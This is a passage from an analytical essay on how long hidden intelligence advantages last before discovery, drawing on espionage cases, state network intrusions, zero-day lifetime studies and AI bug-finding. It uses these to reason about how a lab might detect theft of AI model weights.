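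In October 1967 John Walker, a US Navy communications officer who was short of money, walked into the Soviet embassy with a list of settings for an American cipher machine. He spied for the KGB for more than 17 years, until the FBI arrested him in May 1985. The NSA dates the start of his spying to 1968, but USNI News' *The Navy's Biggest Betrayal* (2014) points out that Walker and two of the KGB officers involved all gave the earlier date.

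Walker's most valuable material was key lists, which gave the settings for the navy's cipher machines. The navy changed these settings regularly. Whoever was responsible for an expired list had 72 hours to destroy it, and Walker copied his lists first. In January 1968 North Korea captured the American spy ship Pueblo with a working KW-7, the navy's main cipher machine, and probably passed it to the Soviets. The loss would have mattered little if the keys had stayed secret, but Walker was now giving them to the KGB. After he retired from the navy in 1976, he relied on a friend, Jerry Whitworth, who had a similar job, and later recruited his brother and son.

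Walker delivered material only about twice a year, so the Soviets usually had to read recorded messages months after the navy had sent them. Yurchenko told the FBI that the Soviets had deciphered more than a million messages. In 1994, a Russian who said he had led the work described a more modest operation, with a staff of 25 and a low daily output.

American officers had noticed hints of a leak. Smith (1997), in *Ultra and the Walker Case*, writes that Soviet intelligence ships regularly turned up at the right place and time to watch American exercises and weapons tests. From the early 1970s Rich Haver, a leading naval analyst, saw signs that the Soviets knew things they shouldn't, and he privately wondered about the navy's communications. But he had no proof, and investigators usually blamed careless conversations or patterns in the movement of supplies. This explanation was hard to refute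 because those weaknesses were real. The German inquiries had the same difficulty with direction finding and radar.

Smith, a navy captain, suspects that the NSA was also biased because it was responsible for the ciphers, and that the cost of replacing equipment worldwide made everyone more willing to believe it was secure. The NSA became worried after learning that the KGB had created a department to recruit foreign cipher clerks. An NSA study correctly concluded that keys were easy to compromise. NSA engineers also found that the navy was sending six times as much traffic through the KW-7 as was safe, and began designing an extra circuit board to strengthen the machine, but this would not have stopped a man who was copying the keys. Maertens had made the opposite mistake in 1941 by looking only for stolen keys.

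Walker's wife Barbara found out within a year of his first visit to the embassy. She told the FBI in November 1984, after their divorce. The agent who interviewed her noted that she was drinking vodka, judged that she might be acting out of spite, and recommended no follow-up, and his office filed the report. A month later a supervisor noticed it during a routine check of inactive files and sent it to Norfolk, Virginia, where agents took it seriously. Earlier in 1984 Whitworth had written anonymously to the FBI, offering to reveal a spy ring, but he lost his nerve and the bureau could not trace him.

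### Aldrich Ames and Robert Hanssen

Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who worked on Soviet operations, began selling secrets to the KGB in April 1985. He later admitted betraying virtually every Soviet agent he knew of who was working for the CIA or other Western services. The Soviets arrested and executed so many of them in 1985 and 1986 that the losses were obvious to the CIA and FBI.

Ames was only one of several possible explanations for the losses. Edward Lee Howard, a former CIA officer who escaped to Moscow in 1985, had also betrayed operations to the Soviets, which could explain some of the losses but not all. Investigators also considered whether the KGB had entered the Moscow embassy or was reading the CIA's communications, a reasonable worry so soon after the discovery of the bugged typewriters.

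Meanwhile Ames was living far beyond his salary of less than $70,000. He bought a $540,000 house with cash, and a new Jaguar. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994) suggests that this spending raised no questions at the CIA, but its appendix contains a CIA memo from December 1990 about his unexplained wealth. Ames had told colleagues that his wife's family was rich. In 1992 a CIA investigator found that the dates of his bank deposits matched those of his meetings with a Soviet diplomat. The FBI arrested him in February 1994, nearly nine years after he started spying.

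Some betrayals remained unexplained, so the FBI kept looking for another spy. It decided early that he worked at the CIA and spent years investigating an innocent employee there. The spy was Robert Hanssen, who worked in the FBI's own Soviet counterintelligence section for much of his career. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003) concluded that the bureau had focused on "the wrong suspect at the wrong agency" from the beginning.

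Hanssen's spying began in November 1979 and ended with his arrest in February 2001, just over 21 years later. He was active for only about half of that time, from 1979 to 1981, from 1985 to 1991 and again from 1999. During the long gaps he passed no documents and collected no money, so anyone watching him would have had less to notice. He also lacked the usual warning signs. He attended Mass every day, spent modestly and had no drinking or gambling problem.

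But colleagues knew he talked about sensitive cases to people who had no need to know. He once broke into his colleagues' and superiors' computers, then reported it himself, saying he had wanted to show that security was poor, and nobody questioned the story. When technicians found password-breaking software on his computer, he said he had been trying to connect a colour printer. The FBI did not record most of these incidents, so a new supervisor would not have seen a pattern. It also never gave him a lie detector test or asked him to disclose his finances.

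In late 2000 the FBI obtained information from a Russian source that identified Hanssen. The bureau offered him a senior post at headquarters so it could watch him, and arrested him about three months after opening the investigation.

### Why insiders are hard to catch

Most technical protection is designed to keep a secret from people who aren't allowed to see it, but a well-placed insider is allowed. Walker didn't need to break the navy's encryption, because handling its keys was his job. Pelton sold the NSA's secrets from memory after he had left the agency, so a search at the gate couldn't have found them.

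Insiders can also find out how the organisation is trying to catch them. Smith observes that Walker and Whitworth would have told the Soviets at once if the navy had introduced a new cipher system. Hanssen searched the FBI's case database for his own name and address to see whether anyone was investigating him. The system could record such searches, but the FBI reviewed the records only after someone made an allegation.

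The case of Jonathan Pollard, a US Navy analyst who spied for Israel from 1984, suggests that more attention could have caught other spies sooner. In September 1985 his commanding officer learned that he had been searching databases for material unrelated to his work. A month later a co-worker saw him leave with classified documents. A check of his computer use showed that he had obtained a huge number of reports on the Middle East, and the FBI arrested him in November, after little more than a year of spying. But Pollard was reckless and took documents out three times a week. An insider who takes only what his job requires him to read is much harder to spot in a log.

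Organisations often learn about a spy from another person, because his employer may have records only of ordinary work, while his foreign handlers, their superiors and perhaps his family know what he is really doing. A KGB defector led the FBI to Pelton, a Russian source to Hanssen, and an East German source to James Hall, who had sold secrets about American eavesdropping in Berlin. Walker's ex-wife turned him in. Ames is a partial exception, because his bank records did much to identify him, but investigators were looking for a spy only because so many of their agents in the Soviet Union had disappeared.

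A careful intelligence service can reduce the risk of such a betrayal. The FBI believed that no more than three people in the Soviet embassy in Washington knew about Walker at any one time, and the KGB had warned him not to tell his family anything. Hanssen's handlers had less control over what happened to their files after the Soviet Union collapsed.

If an employee of an AI lab copied model weights for a foreign intelligence service, the lab might similarly not find out until someone on the other side revealed the theft. Governments recruit agents inside such services, but companies usually do not. The lab would therefore depend on its government to learn of the theft and to decide that warning the lab was worth the risk to the source.

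## Network intrusions and undisclosed software flaws

Walker and Hanssen needed jobs that gave them access to secrets, but a network intruder can get the same access as an employee from another country by using a software flaw or a stolen password. Some intruders have copied files from technology companies and stayed hidden for more than a year. These cases are the closest historical match to a theft of model weights.

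An intruder can keep access to a network after the zero-day used to enter it is patched, because installing a fix does not remove someone already inside. A zero-day can also remain useful after any single intrusion ends, since an intelligence service can use it against many victims over several years. Many intruders never use a zero-day.

### EternalBlue

The Washington Post reported in May 2017 that the NSA had used a flaw in Windows file sharing for more than five years. The agency told Microsoft about the flaw only after learning that somebody had stolen EternalBlue, the tool it had built to exploit it. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, and a month later a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool. In May and June, attackers used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry and NotPetya, two destructive programs that hit organisations around the world. Many victims had not installed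 the fix. In *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities*, Herr and Schneier (2017) present the two attacks as harm resulting from a government's decision to keep flaws secret.

A theft exposed the flaw before Microsoft or any Windows user had found it. The NSA may have lost exclusive use of related tools even earlier. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a Chinese group had been using versions of some NSA tools since March 2016, a year before the leak. Symantec thought the group had probably reconstructed them after observing an NSA attack. If so, a second intelligence service shared part of the advantage for a year without any public sign of it.

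### Intruders who stayed for months or years

SolarWinds, an American company, sells software for managing computer networks. Russian intelligence had broken into its systems by September 2019, and the company later found signs of intruders from January 2019. From March 2020, the Russian intruders hid malicious code in the updates that SolarWinds sent to its customers. About 18,000 customers installed these updates, but the intruders went further into the networks of only about 100 companies and nine US federal agencies. The code stayed inactive for up to two weeks, then disguised its messages as ordinary SolarWinds traffic.

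FireEye, a security firm that was itself a victim, exposed the operation in December 2020. Its staff had noticed that somebody had registered a second phone to an employee's account, and they traced the intrusion to the SolarWinds update. Discovery therefore took between 15 months and almost two years, and it could have come sooner. Wired reported in 2023 that the US Justice Department had noticed strange traffic from a SolarWinds server in May 2020 and asked for help, but SolarWinds' engineers found nothing wrong with their code.

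Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a Chinese group that broke into American power, water, transport and communications networks. In February 2024, CISA, the NSA and the FBI reported that the group had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years. It mostly used valid passwords and the administrative tools already on the victims' machines, which left little malicious software to find. The agencies believed it was preparing to disrupt services in a crisis. A theft of weights would probably stay hidden for less than five years, because a thief has to move data out, while an intruder waiting to disrupt services can stay quiet.

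Salt Typhoon, another Chinese group, broke into American phone companies, stole call records and reached systems that the companies used for court-ordered wiretaps. The public learned of this in the autumn of 2024. American and allied agencies later traced the campaign back to at least 2021, so the group had been operating for about three years before the public found out, though not necessarily inside any one company for all that time.

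The BRICKSTORM campaign is more like a theft from an AI lab. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram et al., 2025) describes how suspected Chinese spies broke into American technology companies, law firms and other businesses, and went undetected for an average of 393 days. They kept their access open with BRICKSTORM, a hidden program they installed on network appliances and on servers that manage virtual machines. These devices usually cannot run the monitoring software that companies put on ordinary computers. In several cases the spies used valid credentials to log in to a company's internal code store and download whole repositories, which can look much like an employee's activity.

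Investigators often could not work out how the spies had got in, because the victims had already deleted the relevant logs. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) says companies normally keep logs for 90 days. A company that did so and discovered an intrusion on day 393 would have no logs from the first 303 days, and a thief could have copied everything he wanted in the first week. In several cases, the spies had removed BRICKSTORM before anyone looked, and investigators found it only in old backups. At one company, the spies installed a copy after the victim had begun investigating, and set it to stay silent for months. Gizmodo's *Google Warns That China-Linked Malware Will Haunt Networks for Years* reports that Google expects companies might keep finding traces for at least two more years.

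In February 2026, Google reported that a suspected Chinese group, UNC6201, had been exploiting a zero-day in Dell's RecoverPoint, a product for backing up virtual machines, since at least mid-2024. Kutscher cites this case as a recent example of attackers acting before a fix exists. The same month, Cisco disclosed that an attacker had since 2023 been using a zero-day in equipment that links companies' offices.

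### How long a zero-day lasts

The best evidence on how long zero-days stay undisclosed comes from the attacker's side. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) used records from 2002 to 2016 of 207 exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. The records came from a private group that the study calls BUSBY, and governments used many of its products. For each flaw, analysts noted when the group had found it, then spent 30 to 45 minutes searching databases and mailing lists to see whether an outsider had since published it. They had usable dates for 127 exploits.

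Many of the flaws were still secret when the study ended, so the researchers could not average their lifetimes. They used a method that medical researchers apply to patients who are still alive at the end of a trial. Suppose outsiders publish one of ten flaws in its first year. Three of the other nine are too new to have been tracked for a second year, and outsiders publish one of the remaining six in its second year. The estimated chance that a flaw stays secret for two years is then 9/10 × 5/6, or 75 percent.

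By this method, half of BUSBY's flaws stayed secret for at least 5.07 years. A quarter became public within about a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. The better-known average of 6.9 years depends on the further assumption that a flaw has the same chance of becoming public each year, however old it is. The margin of error on that average runs from 5.4 to 8.8 years.

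These lifetimes run from the day BUSBY found a flaw until an outsider published it. They leave out the years before the group found it, and another government could have found the same flaw and kept it secret. A flaw can also stop working earlier if programmers happen to rewrite that part of the software. One team of exploit developers said they preferred their flaws to stop working this way after 18 months, so that customers would buy new ones. BUSBY also withheld 20 to 30 exploits as too sensitive to share. If those were its best, the true lifetimes may have been longer.

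Newer figures seem much lower. *Zero Day Attacks* (2026) examined 937 zero-days and found an average window of 34.2 days and a median of nine, compared with about 320 days in an older study. But its main databases list flaws that defenders had caught attackers using. One of them, from Google's Project Zero, records when someone noticed each flaw being used and when the maker fixed it, so the window probably measures how fast makers respond. By that measure, the Cisco flaw could count as short-lived even though an attacker had used it for more than two years.

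Attackers seem to be acting sooner relative to the fix. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026), which draws on 3,549 pairs of flaws and exploits, reports that the share of exploited flaws that attackers could use on or before the day of disclosure has roughly tripled since 2018. Kutscher estimates that exploitation comes, on average, seven days before the fix. None of these newer studies used an attacker's own records, so they cannot replace RAND's estimate of how long an unused or undetected zero-day lasts. However, RAND's data are now at least ten years old.

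### How often two people find the same flaw

A secret flaw is safer to keep if other people are unlikely to find it. Ablon and Bogart found that in a typical year, outsiders discovered and published 5.76 percent of the flaws in BUSBY's stock. The figure was under 1 percent for a 90-day period and 40 percent for the whole 14 years.

The yearly figure of 5.76 percent does not fit well with an average life of 6.9 years, which under the model's assumption would mean that 13 or 14 percent became public each year. The yearly figure is a median across years that varied widely, and the researchers could include exploits whose dates were too incomplete for the lifetime calculation. The lifetimes are the better guide to how likely a single flaw is to stay secret, because they are measured from the day the group found each flaw.

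*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found more overlap. It examined over 2,600 reports of flaws, nearly all serious, in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and the encryption library OpenSSL. It counted a flaw as rediscovered if two different people or organisations had reported it. By that definition, 12.7 percent of all the flaws were rediscovered. The rate was 10.8 percent in Chrome (195 of 1,798) and 21.9 percent in Android (77 of 352). Most duplicates came quickly. Within three months of the first report, somebody else had reported 9.5 percent of the Chrome flaws and 20.2 percent of the Android ones.

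Much of the gap comes from differences in who was searching and what they were looking for. Many researchers search Chrome and Android in the hope of rewards, often with the same automated tools, so two of them can easily find the same flaw. BUSBY's staff were looking for flaws they could turn into reliable exploits, probably with different methods. Flaws that are easier to find may also be rediscovered more often. In figures from Bugcrowd, a company that runs reward programmes, the rediscovery rate was 16.9 percent for the most serious flaws and 28.1 percent for the next level down.

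How each team counted also affects its results. Herr and colleagues could count a duplicate only if it was reported before the fix, since nobody gets credit for reporting a flaw that is already public. They probably missed some rediscoveries. For example, OpenSSL's records credit only one finder of Heartbleed, a severe flaw that two teams found within days of each other in 2014. But some duplicates may not be independent, because news of a flaw in one part of a program draws others to search there.

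Herr and colleagues think the rate in Ablon and Bogart's RAND study is too low. Ablon and Bogart warn that their rate applies only to collections like the one they studied, but an intelligence service's collection is probably similar, so their lower rate is more relevant to a top-tier adversary. Neither study measured how often two such services find the same flaw. The Shadow Brokers leak gives a hint, since somebody else had already found one of its five serious flaws and the software's maker had fixed it, but five flaws chosen by a thief are too few to give a rate.

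### What dwell-time statistics measure

Mandiant, an investigations firm owned by Google, publishes the most widely quoted figures on dwell time, which is how long an intruder is in a network before being detected. Its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a worldwide median of 14 days for the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025, up from 11 the year before. A lab's managers might conclude that an intruder who had been in their network for months would probably have been discovered.

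But ransomware gangs, who lock a victim's files and demand payment, have to announce themselves to get paid. In 44 percent of ransomware cases, the victim first learned of the intrusion from the attacker. Dwell time in these cases measures how long the gang took to prepare its demand, which has little to do with how well the victim searches for intruders. Across all cases, 14 percent of victims first learned of the intrusion from the attacker, 34 percent from outsiders such as security firms or the police, and the rest from their own staff.

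A median also does not show how long the longest intrusions lasted. Suppose a firm investigates eleven intrusions. Victims discovered the six by criminals after 2, 4, 6, 9, 12 and 14 days, and the five by spies after 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 days. The median of all eleven is 14 days, and it would still be 14 days if every spy had stayed ten times as long.

Mandiant found a median of 122 days for espionage alone, and the same median for North Koreans who get hired as remote IT workers under false identities. Even these figures include only detected intrusions.

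Because the 122-day median covers only intrusions that were eventually discovered, it does not mean that a victim has an even chance of noticing a spy within four months. If victims eventually discover half of all such intrusions, they discover only a quarter within 122 days. If they eventually discover one in ten, they discover only 5 percent in that time. Nobody outside the intelligence services knows the real proportion, and each service can know only about its own operations and those it has uncovered.

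### What AI bug-finding changes

In 2026 AI models began finding old flaws in large numbers. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days within a few weeks, nearly all without human guidance, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It wrote that many were 10 or 20 years old and that the oldest had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. That is how long the flaw had existed, and possibly nobody had known about it in that time.

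Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing. The newsletter Resilient Cyber reports that about 50 of them found more than 10,000 serious flaws in roughly a month. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* objects that Anthropic had not said how often the model raised false alarms. Outside contractors had agreed with the model's severity ratings in 89 percent of 198 cases, but this doesn't show how many false alarms people had to discard first. A high false-alarm rate would mean more work for defenders, but it would not cast doubt on the confirmed flaws.

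An intelligence service with a stock of zero-days will lose some of them to a search on this scale, but its own staff can also search with AI. Suppose attackers and defenders each find the same fraction of all the flaws in a program, independently of each other. If each side finds 5 percent, 4.75 percent of all the flaws are known only to the attackers. That share rises to 25 percent if each side finds half, and falls to 9 percent if each finds 90 percent. Better tools for everyone could therefore help attackers at first and defenders later. Defenders would do better if they got the tools first, or if similar models tended to find the same flaws.

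A test on Windows suggests that the defenders' share is still well below half. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) had AI models search the core of a December 2025 version of Windows for flaws. In the main experiment, they found 58 of the 228 flaws that Microsoft went on to fix by September 2026, or about a quarter. Given the timing, the models may have seen a few of the fixes during training.

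The same project found 146 distinct flaws that still crashed the September version. In nine months, neither Microsoft's own work nor outside reports had led to their removal. Attackers could run a similar search, and one of the models the project used came from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that releases its weights publicly. However, attackers would still have to turn a crash into a working exploit, and these flaws would help only those who could already run programs on the machine.

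Software makers have so far kept up with the extra reports. *SoK* (2026), a review of what language models can do in this field, found no noticeable change in the time from report to fix. Chrome's developers took a median of 50 days to fix flaws reported by outsiders from 2020 to 2023, and 36 to 45 days in 2026. When the report named an AI system as the finder, they fixed the flaw in 16 to 26 days. Users still have to install the fixes, and WannaCry spread two months after Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw it exploited.

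AI searches also find some kinds of flaws better than others. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) notes that most documented AI discoveries are flaws that an automatic test can confirm, such as memory errors that crash a program. A missing permission check or a faulty login procedure causes no crash, and finding one requires understanding what the software is supposed to do. An intelligence service that expects to lose its memory flaws could put more effort into finding flaws of this second kind, which might last as long as BUSBY's did.

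There is little sign yet that attackers are exploiting flaws found by AI. VulnCheck, a company that tracks attacks, identified 1,061 AI-discovered flaws in the first half of 2026 and found that attackers had exploited 14 of them. CyberScoop reports that this rate, 1.3 percent, was in line with the rate for all flaws, and The Next Web quotes the researcher behind the count as calling AI discovery "overhyped relative to the evidence available today". The count is useful evidence about criminals who attack widely, but it would miss a state that found a flaw with its own model and used it secretly, because VulnCheck can count only published flaws and detected attacks.

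Shorter-lived zero-days would make long operations more expensive, because intelligence services would have to replace their tools more often. They would do less to stop a thief who needs only one working flaw for a few days. BUSBY's developers took a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into a working exploit, even before AI could help. Fixing a flaw also doesn't show whether somebody has already used it. A lab that patched a server in 2026 to fix a flaw found by Mythos Preview would need logs from 2023 to learn whether somebody had used the flaw that year.

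## What ends a hidden advantage, and which cases are never counted

A lab that monitors its own systems for theft is relying on a method that seldom worked for the victims in the best-known cases. The table lists 17 hidden advantages with reasonably clear dates, all counted from first use. It omits the mathematical leads, because their lengths measure something different, and the Volt Typhoon, Salt Typhoon and BRICKSTORM campaigns, because intruders entered many networks at different times and each victim had its own date of discovery.

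| Advantage | Mechanism | Working life | Time to discovery | Time to disclosure | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval Enigma | broken cipher | 4 years | 33 years | 33 years | Germany surrendered |
| Naval Cypher No. 3 | broken cipher | 1½ years | 16 months | up to 16 years | the Allies found proof in German messages |
| Venona | reused one-time pads | 37 years | about 2 years | 44 years | the Americans stopped work on the old messages |
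| Crypto AG | weakened machines | about 48 years | 6 years for a flaw, 50 for proof of who owned the company | 50 years | the CIA sold the assets |
| Dual EC | weakened standard | up to 7 years | 1 year for a warning, 7 for strong evidence | 7 years | Snowden leaked documents |
| Juniper | altered software | over 3 years | over 3 years | over 3 years | the company reviewed its code |
| Great Seal | microphone | 7 years | 7 years | 15 years | a suspicious ambassador had the house searched |
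| Embassy typewriters | hidden sensors | nearly 8 years | nearly 8 years | 8½ years | an ally's tip led to X-rays |
| Berlin Tunnel | cable tap | 11 months | known in advance | 11 months | the Soviets dug it up |
| Ivy Bells | cable tap | almost 10 years | about 9 years | about 15 years | a former NSA analyst sold the secret |
| John Walker | spy | 17½ years | 17½ years | 17½ years | his former wife told the FBI |
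| Aldrich Ames | spy | nearly 9 years | nearly 9 years | nearly 9 years | the CIA investigated its losses |
| Robert Hanssen | spy | 21 years | 21 years | 21 years | a Russian source identified him |
| Jonathan Pollard | spy | over 1 year | over 1 year | over 1 year | colleagues noticed his behaviour |
| EternalBlue | zero-day | over 5 years | over 5 years | over 5 years | thieves stole the tool, and the NSA told Microsoft |
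| Flame | forged certificate | just over 2 years | just over 2 years | just over 2 years | outside researchers exposed it |
| SolarWinds | infected updates | 15 months to 2 years | 15 months to 2 years | 15 months to 2 years | a security firm traced its own break-in |

### How the victims found out

An advantage sometimes lasted after the victim discovered it. Moscow knew about Venona for about 35 years before the Americans stopped working on it, and Crypto AG's customers kept buying after they had found flaws.

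In five of the 17 cases, the victim learned the secret from the other side. Soviet agents gave away Venona and the Berlin Tunnel, Pelton sold the secret of Ivy Bells, a Russian source identified Hanssen, and German messages revealed that Germany was reading Naval Cypher No. 3. In three more, an outsider provided the crucial information: an ally in the typewriter case, Walker's ex-wife in his, and security researchers in the Flame case. Leaks or thefts exposed Crypto AG's owners, Dual EC and EternalBlue. The Germans learned from a retired British officer's book that Enigma had been broken.

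That leaves five victims who made the discovery themselves. Two of them did so through special investigations. Kennan already suspected a bug when technicians found the Great Seal device, and the CIA was looking for a traitor because its agents had been disappearing. Only three made the discovery through ordinary monitoring: Juniper reviewed its code, FireEye noticed an unfamiliar phone in the SolarWinds case, and Pollard's colleagues became suspicious of him. Even that overstates how often monitoring worked, because FireEye was one of about a hundred companies that the SolarWinds intruders had penetrated deeply, and most of the others found out because FireEye made the intrusion public.

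All three discoveries came within about three years of the start. Ordinary monitoring caught none of the advantages in the table that lasted longer.

Companies seem to be much better at noticing intrusions, judging by Mandiant's figures. In 2025 the victim's own staff were the first to notice 52 percent of the intrusions Mandiant investigated, up from 43 percent the year before. But 41 percent of the groups it observed were after money, which gave them less reason to stay hidden, and only 16 percent were spies.

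No routine change of system permanently ended an advantage in the table, although one shut the British out of the Atlantic U-boat cipher for ten months. Routine changes probably end advantages often, but they leave historians little to write about because the victim doesn't know that anything has happened. The 207 exploits in BUSBY's records give some idea of how often this occurs. Ablon and Bogart found that outsiders had reported the flaws behind 69 of them, and those flaws then received security fixes. Programmers had removed the flaws behind another 21 by rewriting the code, apparently without realising they were there. BUSBY had published eight itself, in some cases because it expected somebody else to find them soon.

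Exploit developers told Ablon and Bogart that their exploits most often stopped working because the vulnerable code was rewritten. BUSBY's records don't support this, although the status of 24 exploits was uncertain. None of the developers believed that a customer had exposed a flaw by using an exploit, but customers seldom tell them how they use exploits.

Careless use of the intelligence contributed to only one ending in the table. The KGB arrested so many of the agents Ames had betrayed that the CIA was almost certain to notice, but it still took more than eight years to catch him. Reagan's speech about Libya's messages was at least as careless, yet the Crypto AG operation continued for decades afterward. Victims may be slow to draw the right conclusion, but owners of a hidden advantage also work hard to keep the evidence from them.

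### Using an advantage without losing it

Wartime regulations for handling Ultra, which the NSA later released, warned that "any ill-considered action" based on it could lead the enemy to change his systems. The Allies would then lose their knowledge of his operations "on all fronts", a risk that one successful raid rarely justified.

*Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) models this trade-off mathematically. Each year, the owner of an advantage sees how much is at stake and decides whether to use it. The advantage's persistence, P, is the chance that it will still work next year if unused, and its stealth, S, is the chance that it will still work after the owner has used it.

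Suppose the roll of a die sets the stakes, so that using the advantage is worth between 1 and 6 points, and a point next year is worth 0.9 points today. The owner chooses a threshold and acts only when the die reaches it. If q is the chance of reaching the threshold and G is the average gain when that happens, the advantage is worth

qG / [1 − 0.9P + 0.9q(P − S)].

For an advantage with a persistence of 80 percent and a stealth of 40 percent, the best policy is to ignore the 1s and 2s and wait for a 3 or higher. Then q is 2/3 and G is 4.5, so the advantage is worth 3 / 0.52, or about 5.8 points. Using it every year would give 5.5 points, and waiting for a 6 would give only 2.9, because the owner would have an even chance of losing the advantage before using it.

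An owner should be more patient if the advantage is likely to last while unused. With a persistence of 100 percent and a stealth of 50 percent, the owner should wait for a 4. If using the advantage adds no risk, the owner should use it every year. Rare but very large stakes also favour waiting. If the six stakes double at each step from 1 to 32, the owner in the first example should wait for a 4 instead of a 3.

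Axelrod and Iliev apply the model to Stuxnet, a program that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant and avoided detection for 17 months. It relied on four zero-days, and somebody could have fixed one of them at any time, so its owners had reason to use it quickly. The model fits what happened, but that is only weak evidence for it because Axelrod and Iliev estimated Stuxnet's persistence and stealth after the event.

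Suspicion can also build gradually. Wang (2024), in *Strategically Acting on Information*, models a victim who tracks how often her opponent guesses her moves. Suppose she starts as if he had already guessed right once in four tries, and breaks off contact if his rate rises above one half. The opponent secretly knows every move in advance. He can guess right twice in a row, which brings the record to three in six, but a third correct guess would make it four in seven and end the game. If he deliberately guesses wrong first, his next correct guess makes it four in eight. He can then alternate wrong and right guesses indefinitely without exceeding one half.

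Alternating is worthwhile if he values a success in the next round at more than about 62 percent of a success now. If he is less patient, he should take the third success and lose the advantage. So a state that would hold back in a long war would use everything it knew if it faced defeat next month.

The victim in this model never considers whether a failure was deliberate, and Wang admits that a real victim might notice the pattern. The German navy did not notice in 1941, when it took the bungled British ambush at Tarrafal Bay as evidence that Enigma was safe. The British failure there was accidental.

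Using a hidden advantage sparingly makes it last longer but gives the owner less from it each year, so the longest-lived advantages were not necessarily the most valuable. A thief who has copied a model's weights can use them where the lab can't see, so he needs to be sparing mainly if he wants to keep his access to the lab and steal the next model too.

### Advantages that are still secret

The table can include only advantages that somebody has disclosed. Suppose states gained some hidden advantages in 2000, of which half last 5 years and half last 40, and each becomes public when it ends. The true average is 22.5 years. An observer in 2026 knows only about the advantages that ended in 2005, because the rest stay secret until 2040. He therefore calculates an average of 5 years and can't detect the error from his data.

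The long cases are missing from the data altogether, a problem statisticians call truncation. Censoring is a milder problem, in which the observer knows that a case exists but not when it will end. If the observer in 2026 had a complete list of the advantages that began in 2000, he would know that half of them had already lasted 26 years. He could then say that the average was at least 15.5 years, without knowing how much longer those would last.

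Ablon and Bogart could account for censoring because BUSBY's records included flaws that were still secret. They also had to assume that those flaws would become public at about the same rate as the flaws they had followed for longer. Outsiders have no list of the wiretaps, spies and network intrusions that are still active, so they can't use this method for those cases.

Leaving out flaws that are still undiscovered can make the average lifespan look much shorter. In *Quantifying Vulnerability Lifespans for U.S. Marine Corps Joint Cyber Weapons*, Tierney, Wilson and colleagues studied 233 software flaws that had already been found and fixed. Across nine types of product, the highest average lifespan was only 1,115 days, or about three years, compared with Ablon and Bogart's average of 6.9 years. Some of the gap comes from definitions, since Tierney's team counted from the last major software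 release before somebody discovered the flaw. But a sample of only fixed flaws is also bound to miss the ones that last longest.

Truncation also makes it hard to tell whether secrets have become harder to keep. Just Security's *The Declining Half-Life of Secrets* argues that secrets agencies might once have kept for 25 years now come out much sooner, and it gives plausible reasons. Leakers can publish online without persuading a newspaper, and agencies depend on contractors and technologists who may feel little loyalty to them. Agencies also break into networks more often, which carries a risk of detection that they didn't face when listening from outside the target's territory.

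The table is weak evidence for this argument, because it would look much the same if nothing had changed. All five advantages that began in 2006 or later became public within about seven years, while Enigma took 33 years and Crypto AG took 50. But if one 5-year advantage and one 40-year advantage had begun every year since 1970, by 2026 both kinds would be public for every starting year up to 1986, and only the 5-year ones after that. The average length of the public cases would fall from 22.5 years for advantages that began in 1986 to 5 years for those that began in 1987, even though states were keeping secrets as well as before.

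Official secrecy rules add to the delay. American agencies must normally declassify documents after 25 years, so papers written in 2005 would not come out until 2030, and later if an exemption applied. The historian Budiansky (2010) complained in *Intelligent intelligence history* that secrecy about Cold War signals intelligence had "profoundly distorted the historical record". The argument about disloyal contractors applies mainly to agencies in open societies, so it is less reassuring for an American lab worried about Chinese or Russian intelligence.

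### How fast people give secrets away

In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) tried to measure how quickly the people who share a secret reveal it. If each of N people has a chance p of giving it away in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Grimes estimated p from three American scandals, assuming that each secret had at least a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did.

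Snowden exposed PRISM, an NSA programme for monitoring internet users, after about six years. Grimes counted all 30,000 NSA employees as sharing the secret and got an exposure rate of about 4 in a million per person per year. An FBI scandal over unreliable forensic tests involved about 500 people and also stayed secret for six years, which gave a rate 60 times higher. At the lower rate, 1,257 people could keep a secret for ten years with a 5 percent risk of exposure, but at the higher rate only about 21 people could.

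Grimes concedes that his estimates may be too high because they come only from secrets that got out. He argues that he more than made up for this by overcounting the people who knew each secret, since probably few NSA employees knew about PRISM. He may be right, but nobody can check whether one error outweighs the other without knowing about the secrets that never got out.

His rates also fit small groups poorly. Even at the higher rate, ten people would have only about a 4 percent chance of giving away a secret in 17 years. Walker's circle was small and his secret lasted that long, but his former wife reported him. The rate may be too low for a secret shared among family and friends, or Walker may have been unlucky and most spies like him remain unknown.

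The motives of the people who know a secret may matter more than their number. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* uses the example of Snowden to explain the philosopher Charles Pigden's idea that a secret is likely to come out if someone stands to lose little and gain a lot by revealing it. Pelton needed money and Walker's marriage had ended badly, so both secrets were at greater risk than one would estimate by counting the people who knew them.

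### Failures that nobody writes about

Another bias makes hidden advantages look longer-lived than they are, because those that fail early leave fewer records. A spy who works undetected for 20 years is the subject of several books and an official inquiry. A microphone that a search team finds in its first week may appear only as a line in a classified file, and an operation that planners abandon before it starts may leave no record.

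Suppose that out of 100 attempts, 60 fail at once, 30 last two years and 10 last 20 years. The average is 2.6 years. If historians write about all ten 20-year cases, ten of the two-year cases and none of the failures, a reader of their books will calculate an average of 11 years.

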